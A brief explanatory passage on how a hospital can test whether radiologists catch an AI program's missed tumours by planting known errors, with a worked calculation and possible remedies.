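A hospital can measure whether its reviewers catch mistakes by planting known errors in their work and removing them before they reach a patient's record. Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors. If the program misses 40 tumours among 1,000 patients who have one, and the reviewers do equally well on real mistakes, they will catch 24 and the other 16 patients will get a false all-clear. The hospital could then have radiologists record their own opinion before they see the program's, give them more time, or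 add a second reader for the riskiest scans, and repeat the test to see whether reviewers catch more errors.
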